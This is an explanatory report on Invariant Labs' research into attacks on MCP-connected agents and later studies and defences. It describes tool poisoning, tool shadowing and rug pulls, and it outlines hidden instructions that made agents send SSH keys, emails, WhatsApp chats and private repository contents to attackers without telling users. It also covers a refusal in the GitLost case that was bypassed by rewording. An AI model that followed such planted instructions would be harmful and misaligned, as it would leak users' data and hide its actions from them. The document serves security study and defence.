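# Invariant Labs' research on MCP tool poisoning, rug pulls and cross-server attacks

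## What is tool poisoning, and how did Invariant Labs demonstrate it?

In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions for an AI agent in the description of a software tool. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling such tools, often over many steps. For example, it may search a mailbox, open a file and then send a message. The model gets its information about each tool from a short description in ordinary language, and it may follow an instruction planted there as if the user had typed it. The Zurich company Invariant Labs named the attack in April 2025.

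Invariant's work concerned the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools. An MCP client is the application, such as the code editor Cursor or the chat program Claude Desktop, that contains the model and connects to servers. In *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out that the word "server" is a little misleading, because most MCP servers are programs that people install and run on their own computers.

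Once connected, the client sends the server a tools/list request, and the server replies with each tool's name, description and expected inputs. The example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2025), the specification page that governed this exchange in April 2025, is a weather tool with a one-line description. The client copies each tool's entry into the model's context, the text the model works from. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the server another request with the arguments and adds the result to the context. The model therefore receives tool descriptions before it calls any tool. The title of Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025), a security firm's account of the same attack, refers to this order.

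Tool poisoning is a form of indirect prompt injection, which Kai Greshake and colleagues had already described in 2023. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that a model reads while working, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. In tool poisoning, the attacker places the instructions in a tool description. Unlike a poisoned web page, which the agent has to open, a poisoned description can be in the context of every task for as long as the server stays connected.

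### The notification of 1 April 2025

Invariant Labs spun off from ETH Zurich in 2024. Snyk (2025), the security company that later bought it, lists its leaders as Marc Fischer, Luca Beurer-Kellner and the professors Martin Vechev and Florian Tramèr. Invariant Labs built software for monitoring and restricting what agents do, so it had a commercial interest in the problem it was describing. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025), written by Beurer-Kellner and Fischer, describes two experiments with Cursor.

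For experiment 1, Beurer-Kellner built a small local server with a single tool, which added two numbers and also took a free-text side note as an argument. Most of the tool's description had nothing to do with addition. It contained instructions to read Cursor's MCP configuration file and an SSH key (a credential for logging in to other machines) and put their contents in the side note, on the pretext that the tool would otherwise fail. Further instructions were to talk about arithmetic and not mention the files.

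Cursor's agent followed the hidden instructions, reading both files and sending their contents to the malicious server. The configuration file often holds credentials for other MCP servers, so a single leak could give an attacker access to several accounts. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog did not show the full arguments, so a user could approve the addition without seeing that the file contents would be sent with it.

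How much this adds to the attacker's powers depends on where the server runs. A local server can usually read the user's files without a language model. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* likewise says that a malicious local server can already run any code, because the user runs it. The demonstration matters more for a remote server, where the poisoned description gives the attacker access to files that the server could not open itself. Beurer-Kellner's personal account lists the public half of the SSH key pair, which is not secret, but the notification lists the private half. The configuration file is sensitive in either version.

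In Experiment 2, the more original of the two, Invariant connected Cursor to a trusted server with a tool for sending email and to a malicious server with another bogus addition tool. The addition tool's description contained a false rule that, for technical reasons, every email had to go to a certain address, which was the attacker's, with the real recipient named in the body. When the user asked the agent to email a particular person, the agent sent the message to the attacker without ever calling the addition tool. Its messages to the user did not mention the change, which was visible only in the arguments of the email call.

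Invariant called this tool shadowing, in which a description from one server changes how the agent uses a tool from another. It gets around a principle already in the protocol's specification. Model Context Protocol (2025) states in its architecture chapter that servers should not be able to "see into" one another and that the client application should keep them apart. In experiment 2 the connections did stay apart, and the malicious server had no view into the email server. Their tool descriptions came together only in the model's context. Beurer-Kellner explained that most clients join all tool descriptions into one prompt. Invariant argued that an attacker who also changed the description after the user had approved it (a rug pull) could hijack an agent while the visible log showed only calls to trusted tools.

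Invariant published screenshots of individual successful runs, but did not report a success rate, the number of attempts or which model Cursor was using. The notification also lists Anthropic, OpenAI and the automation service Zapier as susceptible, but includes no experiments on them. Invariant bases this claim on a mechanism common to MCP clients, which makes it reasonable to infer that all three are exposed but doesn't show how often a model would comply.

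### Whose job was it to prevent this?

Invariant presented its results as a critical vulnerability in MCP itself, a "fundamental flaw" that needed fixing in the protocol, servers and clients. Trail of Bits took much the same view three weeks later. Willison argued instead that the danger arises whenever a model with tools reads text from strangers, with or without MCP, and that an ordinary incoming chat message could contain the same instructions as a poisoned tool description.

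Invariant wrote that MCP's security model assumes tool descriptions are trustworthy, which was wrong as stated. The overview of the specification then in force, the revision of 26 March 2025, advised treating descriptions of tool behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server (copy hosted by Glama, 2025). Its tools page recommended that a human should always be able to refuse a tool call, and that clients should show users a call's inputs before sending it, to prevent data leaks. Cursor's dialog in experiment 1 fell short of the recommendation to show inputs, which dates from the protocol's first revision, Model Context Protocol (2024).

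Still, the advice had gaps in the areas Invariant attacked. The overview refers to descriptions of behaviour "such as annotations", but annotations are a separate, optional field. They label, for instance, whether a tool only reads data or can destroy it, and Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) call these labels hints. The tools page required clients (with a capitalised MUST) to distrust only annotations. It had no such rule for the description field, and it only recommended (with a SHOULD) showing inputs to the user. A model can hardly use a tool without reading what it does, so a client that distrusts a description has to display it to the user, check it somehow or leave the tool out, and the specification did not settle which.

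Sixteen months later, little of this had changed. The current tools page, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), dated 28 July, keeps the same requirement for annotations and still only recommends confirmation prompts and displaying inputs. Willison had suggested in April 2025 that developers treat those recommendations (SHOULD) as requirements (MUST). The draft overview that preceded the July revision, on the protocol's site, keeps the sentence about untrusted descriptions and states that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles.

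If the protocol cannot, the software around it might. Many developers build agents with a framework, a library that sits between the MCP connection and the model. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, filed five vulnerability reports with four organisations, and all four turned them down:

- LangChain's maintainers replied that their library should pass on information exactly as the server supplies it and is "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". They closed another report, about skipped checks on tool inputs, as intended behaviour.
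- Microsoft, answering for its framework AutoGen, replied that an attacker would already have to control the server, and that AutoGen's documentation describes MCP servers as trusted.
- The company deepset, which makes Haystack, also classed the matter as trusted configuration. It expects users to vet an outside server as they would any other outside service, though it promised to make its documentation clearer.

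The remaining report, on rug pulls, went to the maintainers of MCP's own software kit.

These replies are fair for a developer who picks one server and reads its code. They fit less well with the specification, which makes distrust the default. Another part of Microsoft also seems to view the problem differently. On 30 June 2026, the company's incident response team described to customers an attack pattern that uses MCP tools (Microsoft, 2026). According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path*, the team warned that a poisoned description can make an approved agent send out sensitive data in a normal-looking call. Microsoft's two statements are compatible, since a threat to customers need not be a bug in AutoGen, but together they leave customers to deal with the threat.

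Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that no layer accepts responsibility, and add that the specification has no mandatory requirements for handling tool descriptions. The second point is right about the description field, but they overlook the specification's requirement about annotations. They also cite the protocol's first revision, from November 2024, as the current one.

OWASP, a non-profit known for its rankings of software risks, ranks tool poisoning third in its top ten for MCP, which is still in beta, and defines it broadly enough to cover poisoned tool outputs too. The US National Security Agency warned in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that adoption of MCP has outpaced its security model and that safety depends more on the discipline of implementers than on guarantees in the protocol.

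### Do models still follow poisoned descriptions?

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in August 2025, was the first systematic measurement of tool poisoning. It used 45 real MCP servers, with 353 tools between them, to build 1,348 test cases. In each case, the researchers added a poisoned description to those of the legitimate tools, gave the model a harmless request and recorded which tool calls it produced. An attack succeeded if the model followed the poisoned description's instructions by calling a legitimate tool. If the model called the poisoned tool itself, the case counted as a failure because the researchers considered this not stealthy. The success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of valid outputs.

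Across 20 model settings, the average attack success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. The most effective type of attack worked 46.7% of the time. As in Invariant's email experiment, the hidden text altered an argument in a tool call that the user wanted. Models rarely refused, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in fewer than 3% of cases.

Whether an attack succeeded depended heavily on the wording of the hidden text. Wang and colleagues took attack texts that an older benchmark had placed in tool results and moved them into tool descriptions. Against a small Qwen model with reasoning switched on, these texts succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for texts written for tool descriptions. Wang and colleagues suggest that a tool result has more influence because it is the latest thing in the model's context, while a description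 is one entry among many. A demonstration like Invariant's, which used text written to work, is therefore a poor guide to how well the average attempt does.

The finding that drew the most attention was that more capable models were often easier to exploit, supposedly because they follow instructions better. The evidence comes mainly from one model family, Alibaba's Qwen3, and is stronger for reasoning than for size. Turning on reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem in writing before answering, raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points at each of four model sizes. Size had no consistent effect. With reasoning off, the rates from the smallest model to the largest were 14.0%, 5.1%, 23.7% and 17.2%.

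Shaikh and Montaruli tested a newer set of models on 22–24 July 2026 and published their study that November. They tested 11 frameworks, and direct use of OpenAI's interface as a baseline, with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, for a total of 9,720 combinations. In each run, the agent had a legitimate server with tools for files and web requests, a malicious server, and a folder containing a planted secret. A separate web server stood in for the attacker's address and logged whatever it received.

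They counted a run as a success for the attacker if the agent sent a call that was aimed at that address or touched the planted material, or if the address received a request. By this measure, the attacker succeeded in 22.9% of valid runs. Theft was proven in only 255 of the 2,113 successes, or just under 3% of valid runs, where the secret arrived at the attacker's address. This lower figure understates the danger because in 1,067 of the other successes, the agent called a tool on the malicious server that, in the test, only recorded the call. A real attacker's tool could have passed on whatever the call contained.

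The drop from 36.5% to 22.9% isn't evidence of progress, because the two studies tested mostly different models with different attack texts. They also measured attacks differently. Wang and colleagues judged the calls that a model proposed and left out calls to the poisoned tool, while Shaikh and Montaruli required the call to be sent and included calls to malicious tools. Shaikh and Montaruli's 45 scenarios also cover other attack routes, such as instructions in tool results, and the scenarios they class as tool poisoning proper had a rate of 27.2%. The set-up matters a lot, as DeepSeek-R1's rate was 70.9% in *MCPTox* but 3.6% in the later study.

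The later design, unlike *MCPTox*, can test whether the framework makes a difference. For the most part it does not. Nine of the twelve configurations had rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and Shaikh and Montaruli found no intentional defence against tool poisoning in any framework's code. The three outliers' results were side effects of their design. Pydantic AI had a rate of 16.6% because it rejects two tools with the same name, which blocks 14 of the scenarios. AG2 had a rate of 4.6% because it rarely completes the outgoing call that an attacker needs. smolagents, which presents tools to the model as program code, did worst, at 34.4%. Pooling hides some variation, since the rate for Llama 4 Maverick differed by up to 36.5 points among the nine similar frameworks.

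Differences between models were much larger. Amazon Nova Pro had a rate of 49.7%, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2 were at about 44%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was at 12.4%. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest rate, 0.4% (2 successes in 465 valid runs), followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 1.5% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 1.9%. Anthropic's older Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were at 12.5% and 14.5%.

So stronger models are not always easier to exploit. Anthropic's newer models resisted far better than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 had a rate of 43.7%, twice that of its predecessor and higher than that of the much smaller Ministral 3 14B. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely explanation is how much each provider invests in training its models to resist. Elsewhere in the paper, they argue that better instruction-following may make models more susceptible, but their figures for Anthropic do not support this.

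DeepSeek-R1's low rate of 3.6% could reflect poor tool use as easily as resistance, because Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how well each model completes its tasks when it is not under attack. The evidence of resistance is clearer for Opus 4.8, which issued 223 explicit refusals that cited the poisoned description. In 4 of its 10 failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call. The attack scenarios derive from published techniques, which newer models may have been trained on, and the study did not test the models against new attacks written for them.

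## How can an approved server turn malicious, and how did this expose WhatsApp messages?

A rug pull is a change that makes a server or its tool descriptions malicious after the user has approved them. It works because many MCP clients ask for approval only when the user adds a server, but fetch the tool descriptions again when they reconnect. If the client does not compare the new text with the old, the approval carries over to text the user has never seen. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) reported that some clients showed users a tool's description at first but did not tell them when it changed.

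In its notification of 1 April, Invariant Labs compared this with a known problem on the Python Package Index, a public store of Python code, where attackers publish a package and add harmful code to it later. The comparison fits MCP servers that people install as packages, and these users can avoid a bad update by staying on the old version. It fits remote servers less well, because the operator can rewrite the descriptions at any time and the user has no old version to keep. An attacker can also write a local server that changes its descriptions without an update, as Invariant did next.

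MCP lets a server send a message announcing that its list of tools has changed. According to *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026), the official software kit for TypeScript sends this message, but the one for Python does not. The message offers little protection against a malicious server, because the server's operator can choose not to send it.

### The WhatsApp demonstration

For the WhatsApp attack it published on 7 April 2025, Invariant connected Cursor's agent to two servers. The trusted server, whatsapp-mcp, lets an agent read and send messages through the user's personal WhatsApp account. The attacker's server offered a tool that returned a "fact of the day".

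When the attacker's server first started, its tool had a harmless one-line description, which the user approved. On the second launch, the server supplied a different description containing hidden instructions about the WhatsApp server's tool for sending messages. The instructions used a false technical pretext to direct the agent to address outgoing messages to the attacker's number and add the results of any earlier request for the user's list of chats. When the user then asked the agent to message someone, the agent sent both the message and the chat data to the attacker through the trusted WhatsApp server, without having to call the fact tool. The attack combined tool shadowing, as in the earlier email experiment, with a rug pull to get the poisoned description past the user.

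Invariant had built the switch between descriptions into the attacker's program from the start, so the same program ran on both launches. Keeping the approved version of the package would not have protected the user, but comparing the two descriptions would have revealed the change. Invariant Labs noted that an attacker could also show the poisoned text only briefly or only to certain users, which would make the attack hard to trace.

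Sandboxing the malicious server would not have helped either. A sandbox limits which files a program can open and which connections it can make, but this server didn't need to do either. It only supplied text, as every MCP server must, and the agent then exposed the messages using access the user had given it for other purposes. A sandbox is still useful against a local server that tries to steal files directly.

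Invariant's attack got around WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption without breaking it. The encryption keeps outsiders from reading a message on its way between sender and recipient, but the agent was working inside the user's own account, where the messages were already readable. It sent the stolen data to the attacker as a new WhatsApp message, which the attacker could read as its recipient.

Invariant wrote that it could easily extract the user's "entire" chat history "when in context", but elsewhere in the post it left out that condition. Under the instructions it published, the agent would forward only the result of a chat-list call made earlier in the session, and it would have no list to forward if the user had not asked for one. Such a list appears to contain only the latest message from each chat. An attacker could have told the agent to fetch whole conversations first, and it might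 well have complied, but Invariant did not show this. As with the first notification, Invariant gave no success rate.

### An attack with no malicious server

On 9 April, Invariant added a second experiment, in which the user had installed only the trusted WhatsApp server. The attacker, who needed just the user's phone number, sent a WhatsApp message containing instructions, which the agent read when it listed the user's chats. When the agent next sent a message, it redirected the message to the attacker and included the user's recent contacts. Willison raised the same possibility in his post that day.

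This is ordinary indirect prompt injection. The text from the first experiment did not work unchanged, and even after adapting it to the data in which it would appear, Invariant found the attack slightly harder. It hypothesized that models give tool outputs less authority than tool descriptions, perhaps because developers train them to rank instructions by source. It also thought that outputs are less prominent in the model's context, though Wang and colleagues later suggested that they are more prominent. Invariant did not test its explanation, and a handful of attempts against one client could not have settled the question.

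The second experiment is harder to defend against than the first. Willison noted that clients can prevent rug pulls by showing users the original tool descriptions and alerting them to any change. Such alerts would not stop the attack in the second experiment, because every description stayed as the user had approved it. Willison had no convincing remedy for that attack.

### How often do servers change?

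Invariant showed that a rug pull is possible, but not how often servers change after people start using them. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) downloaded the entire official public MCP registry, a directory in which anyone can list a server, in August 2026. It contained 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025. Kraishan then compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one, looking at the server's description, the packages it consists of and the web address of any remote service.

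Just over half of these servers (51.1%) had changed at least one of the three, and 40.6% had changed silently, meaning that the description or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same. The term does not imply that anyone was hiding anything. Most of the silent changes were rewritten descriptions, which occurred at 36.4% of the servers. These descriptions cover the server as a whole and are not the tool descriptions that a model receives. The registry does not record tool definitions, so nobody can use it to count rug pulls of the kind Invariant demonstrated.

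The closest thing to a rug pull in the data is a server that keeps its name but moves its remote service to a different host. Kraishan found 370 of these, or 4.2%. Most are probably routine moves, as Kraishan says, but a developer who changes hosting company leaves the same trace as an attacker who takes over a server, and the study did not investigate whether any of the 370 were malicious. Kraishan also says the move redirects traffic from people who have already installed the server, but notes that clients look up a server's name at installation, so existing installations might keep using the old address.

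Another of Kraishan's conclusions is too broad. Among servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days, so Kraishan infers that a user's review at installation typically describes a server that had already changed the same day. That would be true only for people who installed a server the day it appeared, and it leaves out the servers that never changed. The early changes are more likely to be developers correcting mistakes they noticed after publishing a listing. Servers with silent changes did have about three times the odds of Kraishan's scanner reporting a high-severity weakness in their code. Kraishan suggests that careless development accounts for both.

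### Two later cases

Cursor had a related flaw in how it stored approvals. A software project can include a configuration file that lists MCP servers and the command that starts each one. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), of the security company Check Point, found in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor tied the user's approval to the name of an entry and ignored later changes to its command. Someone with write access to a shared project could therefore add a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it and then replace it with a malicious one. Cursor would run the new command without asking every time the colleague opened the project. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136*, the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, lists its severity as 7.2 out of 10.

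Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix on 29 July. Charikov and colleagues found that even adding a space to an entry now triggers a new approval prompt.

The Cursor attack and Invariant's attack both exploit an approval that stays valid after what was approved has changed. In the Cursor attack, the attacker changes a command and the computer runs it, with no need to manipulate a language model. This gives the attacker far more power than redirecting a message does. The Cursor attack is also easier to prevent, because the client can check the file that contains the command. The fix that Check Point describes would not stop Invariant's attack, because a server can change its tool descriptions without changing its entry in the configuration file.

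The other case, from September 2025, was a real attack. Postmark, an email delivery service, had an official MCP server on GitHub. Someone published a copy on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, under the name postmark-mcp. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package. The security company Koi, which discovered the attack, reported that the first 15 versions worked as they should. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, added a line of code that blind-copied every email to the developer. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a record in a public database of flawed and malicious packages, confirms the version and the method.

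Koi called this the first malicious MCP server found in real use, and warned of tools that behave well for months before they turn malicious. This one turned two days after its first upload. The developer uploaded it on 15 September, according to *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, a notice from ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team. The package had a little over 1,600 downloads before it disappeared from npm. Koi admits that its estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day going to the attacker is guesswork. It assumes that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each at a different organisation that sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The developer deleted the package after Koi made contact, but this did not remove the copies people had already installed.

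The agent called postmark-mcp's email tool as the user wanted, and the server's own code then added the extra recipient. No tool description had to change, so this attack is closer to the malicious Python packages in Invariant's comparison than to Invariant's own demonstration. Users who had stayed on version 1.0.15 would have been safe.

### Should the client ask again or check every call?

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposed an extension to MCP that would make clients ask for approval again whenever a tool's definition changes. The tool's provider would sign the definition, including the description, version number and required permissions, with a private cryptographic key. The client would check the signature, ask the user to approve the tool and store a hash, a short fingerprint of the approved definition. Any change would require a new signed version. If the definition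 changed but the version number did not, the client would treat this as tampering and ask the user about that too.

This would have interrupted Invariant's first WhatsApp attack at the second launch. The user would still have had to read the new description and spot the problem, because a signature only shows who wrote a text. An attacker can sign a poisoned description with their own key. Bhatt and colleagues do claim that their proposal stops "tool poisoning", but they use that term for a tool that impersonates a trusted one, which signatures defend against well. Signatures might have exposed postmark-mcp as a fake if clients had required Postmark's key.

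They would not have caught the extra line of code. The same gap affects Bhatt and colleagues' example of a rug pull, in which a wallpaper tool starts uploading the user's documents after a change on the server. The tool's name and version stay the same, and if its definition does too, the client can't detect the change. Bhatt and colleagues suggest including a hash of the tool's technical interface in the definition, but code can be changed to steal data without changing that interface.

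The proposal also has practical drawbacks, which the paper acknowledges. Providers would have to manage keys, checks would slow the agent down, and the scheme depends on wide adoption. Users would also face more approval prompts. If tool descriptions change nearly as often as the registry entries in Kraishan's census, most of those prompts would be about harmless edits, and people may learn to approve them without reading.

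When the maintainers of MCP's software kit turned down Shaikh and Montaruli's rug-pull report, they replied that the protection is the client's review of tool calls, "not a notification the attacker controls".

A client can detect a changed tool description without any notification or other cooperation from the server, by storing a fingerprint of each description and comparing it with whatever the server sends next. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend this, but none of the frameworks they tested does it. The client would have to keep the fingerprints between sessions, because those frameworks request the tool list at most once per session and Invariant's server did not change its description until its second launch.

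The maintainers' answer could have worked in the WhatsApp case, but it depends on a thorough review of each call. The altered recipient and the extra data were both in the arguments of the call to the WhatsApp server, where such a review could have caught them. It could also have stopped the second experiment, which signed descriptions cannot prevent, so in this respect reviewing calls is the broader protection.

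Cursor did ask the user to confirm the call, but Invariant judged that the dialog would look unproblematic to a non-technical or unaware user. The dialog showed a trusted tool about to do something the user had just requested. As Shaikh and Montaruli observe of a similar feature in the framework Agno, confirmation verifies the action, not what prompted it. The WhatsApp user had no way to know that another server's description had changed since they approved it, a change that would have justified a closer look. The maintainers' answer therefore relies on a dialog that makes the whole call clear and a user who reads it every time. The specification recommends such a dialog but does not require it. Even a perfect review would not have caught the extra recipient in the postmark-mcp case, because the server added it after the client had sent the call.

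Model Context Protocol's security group lists as an open question whether a change after approval should count as a new version, a reason for renewed approval or a security event. A proposal to make servers publish a fingerprint of every tool was still awaiting a decision on 1 May 2026, according to *ADR-004* (2026), a design document from MCP Hangar. MCP Hangar, a separate project, had decided not to wait for the proposal. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the July revision of the specification does require servers to state how long a client may reuse a list of tools before fetching a fresh one, but the stated purpose is to reduce repeated requests.

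## How did a public GitHub issue leak private repositories when every tool was trusted?

The agent had access to private repositories, and it followed instructions that a stranger had posted in a public one. GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which can be public or private, and anyone can file an issue (a bug report or request) on a public repository. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025), Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner showed that one such issue could make an agent publish private information. As in the second WhatsApp experiment, the attack involved no malicious server, and the agent used only GitHub's official MCP server.

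### From the issue to the leak

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner used a demonstration account with several private repositories and one public one, which held a simple Pacman game. They connected the account to Claude Desktop, which was running Anthropic's then-new model Claude 4 Opus.

The planted issue was written as a complaint that the game's author deserved more recognition. Willison reproduced the text the same day in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. It contained requests to read the README file (the introductory page) of all the author's repositories, add a chapter about the author to the game's README, and list every other repository the author was working on. It also said that the author did not care about privacy. The text never mentioned private repositories, but the agent could open them, so "all" included them.

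The owner then asked Claude to look at the open issues. Claude read the planted issue, then read the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request, a proposed change, on the public repository. Anyone can read a pull request on a public repository, so the information leaked whether or not the owner accepted the change. It included the names of private projects and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

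Invariant published the full log of this single demonstration but no success rate. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call. Invariant Labs wrote that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, though it gave no figures. A user who read the prompts would have had a better chance of noticing this attack than the WhatsApp attacks, where the harmful call looked like the one the user had requested. Someone who has asked about bugs in a Pacman game has reason to wonder why the agent is trying to open other repositories. But DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* pointed out that people who use agents intensively tire of checking every call.

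### Toxic agent flows and the lethal trifecta

Invariant called the attack a toxic agent flow, in which untrusted content triggers a harmful sequence of calls to legitimate tools. Users often want an agent to list issues, read files or open pull requests, and the harm came from combining these actions in this order with this data. Checking the tool descriptions for hidden instructions, or for changes since the user approved them, would have found nothing.

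Willison described the same case as a "lethal trifecta". *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explained the idea at more length in June. An agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. In April, Willison had worried about users assembling this combination from several MCP servers, but GitHub's server supplied all three parts by itself.

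A user can check for the trifecta before a session starts, because it depends on what an agent is able to do. Detecting a toxic flow means following the agent's calls, since the flow consists of what the agent actually does. Invariant's term is also broader because it includes flows that end in running malicious code, which can do damage without leaking private data.

The two approaches lead to different advice. Willison tells users never to combine the three capabilities. He is deeply suspicious of "guardrail" products that claim to catch, say, 95% of attacks, which is a failing grade in web security. Invariant sold a product called Guardrails, though it too wrote that many off-the-shelf detectors missed the Pacman issue. Willison's objection applies best to software that guesses whether a text is malicious. It applies less to Invariant's proposal for this attack, a fixed rule about which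 tool calls may follow others.

### Was the access token to blame?

Invariant announced a "critical vulnerability" in GitHub's MCP server. Later in the post, it wrote that the problem lay in the architecture of agent systems rather than in the server's code, and that GitHub alone could not fix it by patching the server.

Many readers blamed the user. GitHub's server uses an access token, a credential that determines which repositories it can reach, and users can limit a token to a single repository. In the Hacker News discussion *GitHub MCP exploited*, one commenter objected that the attack works only if the user has given the model a token for the whole account, which they said was dangerous anyway. Another called Invariant's claim "pretty over-blown", because the user also had to ask the agent to read strangers' text and let it publish the result, but still blamed GitHub's server for allowing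 a session to mix public and private repositories. A third asked how the server could detect that separate calls were related.

Beurer-Kellner agreed in the discussion that overly broad tokens were part of the problem, but replied that people want general agents that they don't have to unlock one repository at a time. One commenter could imagine a user looking at 20 or 30 separate permissions, giving up and creating a token with access to everything. Another admitted to having done so. A third had opened a second GitHub account to limit what Google's coding agent Jules could reach, then learned from a reply that they could have done this on a settings page.

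The critics are right that a narrower token would have prevented this leak, but their conclusion that it was not really an attack is less convincing. The user had let the agent read private files, which did not mean agreeing to make them public. The stranger who filed the issue had not been given access, but got the agent to use its own access on the stranger's behalf. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, as several commenters noted.

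Invariant blamed the GitHub MCP server in its headline but cleared it in the text, which describes the problem more accurately. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* was fairer than the headline, reporting that the demonstration exploited no bug in the server and assumed a certain recklessness that is probably common. Invariant also overstated the problem by writing that any agent using the server was affected, whatever the model. An agent whose token gives it no access to private repositories cannot leak them, and models differ in how readily they follow instructions planted in an issue.

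### Three defences applied to the Pacman case

With a token limited to the Pacman repository, Claude could still have obeyed the issue, but GitHub would have refused its requests to read the private repositories, however persuasive the injected text was. The user would, however, need a different token, or at least a different configuration, for each project. A token for the public game and one private repository would be narrower than the one in the demonstration, but the agent could still leak the private repository's contents into the public one.

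Invariant proposed leaving the broad token in place and limiting the agent to one repository per session. Its rule compares the GitHub calls in a session and stops the agent if two of them name different repositories or owners. Users could apply it through MCP-Scan's proxy mode. In the demonstration, the agent's first call would have been to the Pacman repository, so the rule would have blocked the attempt to open a private README and kept the salary and relocation plans private. The project names might still have leaked, because a search across the whole account need not name any one repository. The rule as printed in the post might allow that search, and the agent could then publish the results in the Pacman repository without breaking the rule.

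Invariant Labs wrote that the rule keeps "full functionality within authorized boundaries", but those boundaries exclude much ordinary work. A developer could not ask the agent to change a library and then update the program that uses it, copy a fix between two projects, or summarise the open issues in all their projects. The rule would also stop an agent from comparing two public repositories, where there is nothing to leak. It covers only GitHub calls, so if the agent also had access to the user's mailbox, an issue could contain instructions to copy emails into a pull request, and the session would still involve only one repository.

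GitHub's secret scanning would not have helped. Since August 2025, its remote MCP server has scanned the inputs of tool calls that involve public repositories and by default blocks a call if it finds an exposed secret. The examples of secrets in GitHub's documentation are tokens, keys and credentials, which often have a recognisable format, unlike a project name, a plan to move abroad or a salary. GitHub acknowledged when it introduced the feature that it "won't stop non-secret data leaks". It would be useful if a private README contained, say, a database password. The scanning tools that GitHub (2026) made generally available in May 2026 also look for credentials, and let an agent check code for them before the developer commits it.

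### Hiding strangers' text from the agent

GitHub's changes in December 2025 addressed the problem more directly. Its MCP server now removes hidden text, such as invisible characters, from issues and pull requests by default. This would not have removed the instructions in the Pacman issue, which were in plain view.

The other change, Lockdown mode, is optional. According to GitHub (2025), it limits what the agent sees in public repositories to content from people with push access, who can change the code directly. The stranger who filed the Pacman issue would not qualify. GitHub's announcement lists the tools for reading a single issue and its comments as affected, but not the tool for listing issues, which the agent in the demonstration appears to have used to find the text. GitHub's documentation, though, describes the filter as covering issues in general. If it does, GitHub could have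 stopped this attack by changing its server, contrary to what Invariant wrote.

The drawback of Lockdown mode is that the owner had asked Claude to look at the open issues, and on a public project many of those come from strangers. GitHub says users may need to turn the mode off for tasks such as sorting issues and detecting spam. In May 2025, DevClass reported on a proposal for such a filter and called it interesting but crude because it would hide many useful contributions.

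Lockdown mode also had a bug that affected only copies of the server shared by several users. The server kept checking access to repositories with the first user's credentials, so it could give wrong answers for everyone else. According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529*, a wrong answer could let an outsider's text through to the model. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* (2026) rates the flaw as medium severity and lists versions 0.22.0 to 1.1.1 as affected.

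### Do such attacks still work on 2026 agents?

A very similar attack worked on GitHub's own Agentic Workflows in 2026. This product runs an agent automatically when something happens in a repository, with no user there to approve its calls. In *GitLost* (2026), Sasi Levi of the security company Noma described a workflow that could post comments, could read the organisation's other repositories and started when someone was assigned an issue. Levi's team filed a public issue that looked like a request from a sales executive. The agent fetched the README of a private repository and posted it in a public comment.

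The agent refused at first. Levi varied the instruction until a version with the word "Additionally" added got past the safeguards. Noma ran the attack on its own repositories and, like Invariant, reported a success but no success rate.

The argument about permissions also came up again. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributed the leak to an over-permissioned workflow and a safeguard that an attacker could bypass through prompting. Noma proposed that GitHub warn users in its documentation about sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that GitHub had not done so, while Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* reported that GitHub updated its documentation after the disclosure.

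More systematic tests suggest that a plain request in an issue now fails against many models. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) attacked automated agents in real GitHub workflows, using their own temporary repositories. One issue, written as a routine diagnostic request, got the coding agent Cline to list its owner's private repositories in public. Cline was running GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, and the same kind of attack failed against the Claude and Gemini workflows. Six of nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, resisted every attack that tried to steal data or sway a code review through the text of an issue or pull request. Recent Claude models also did well against poisoned tool descriptions in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests.

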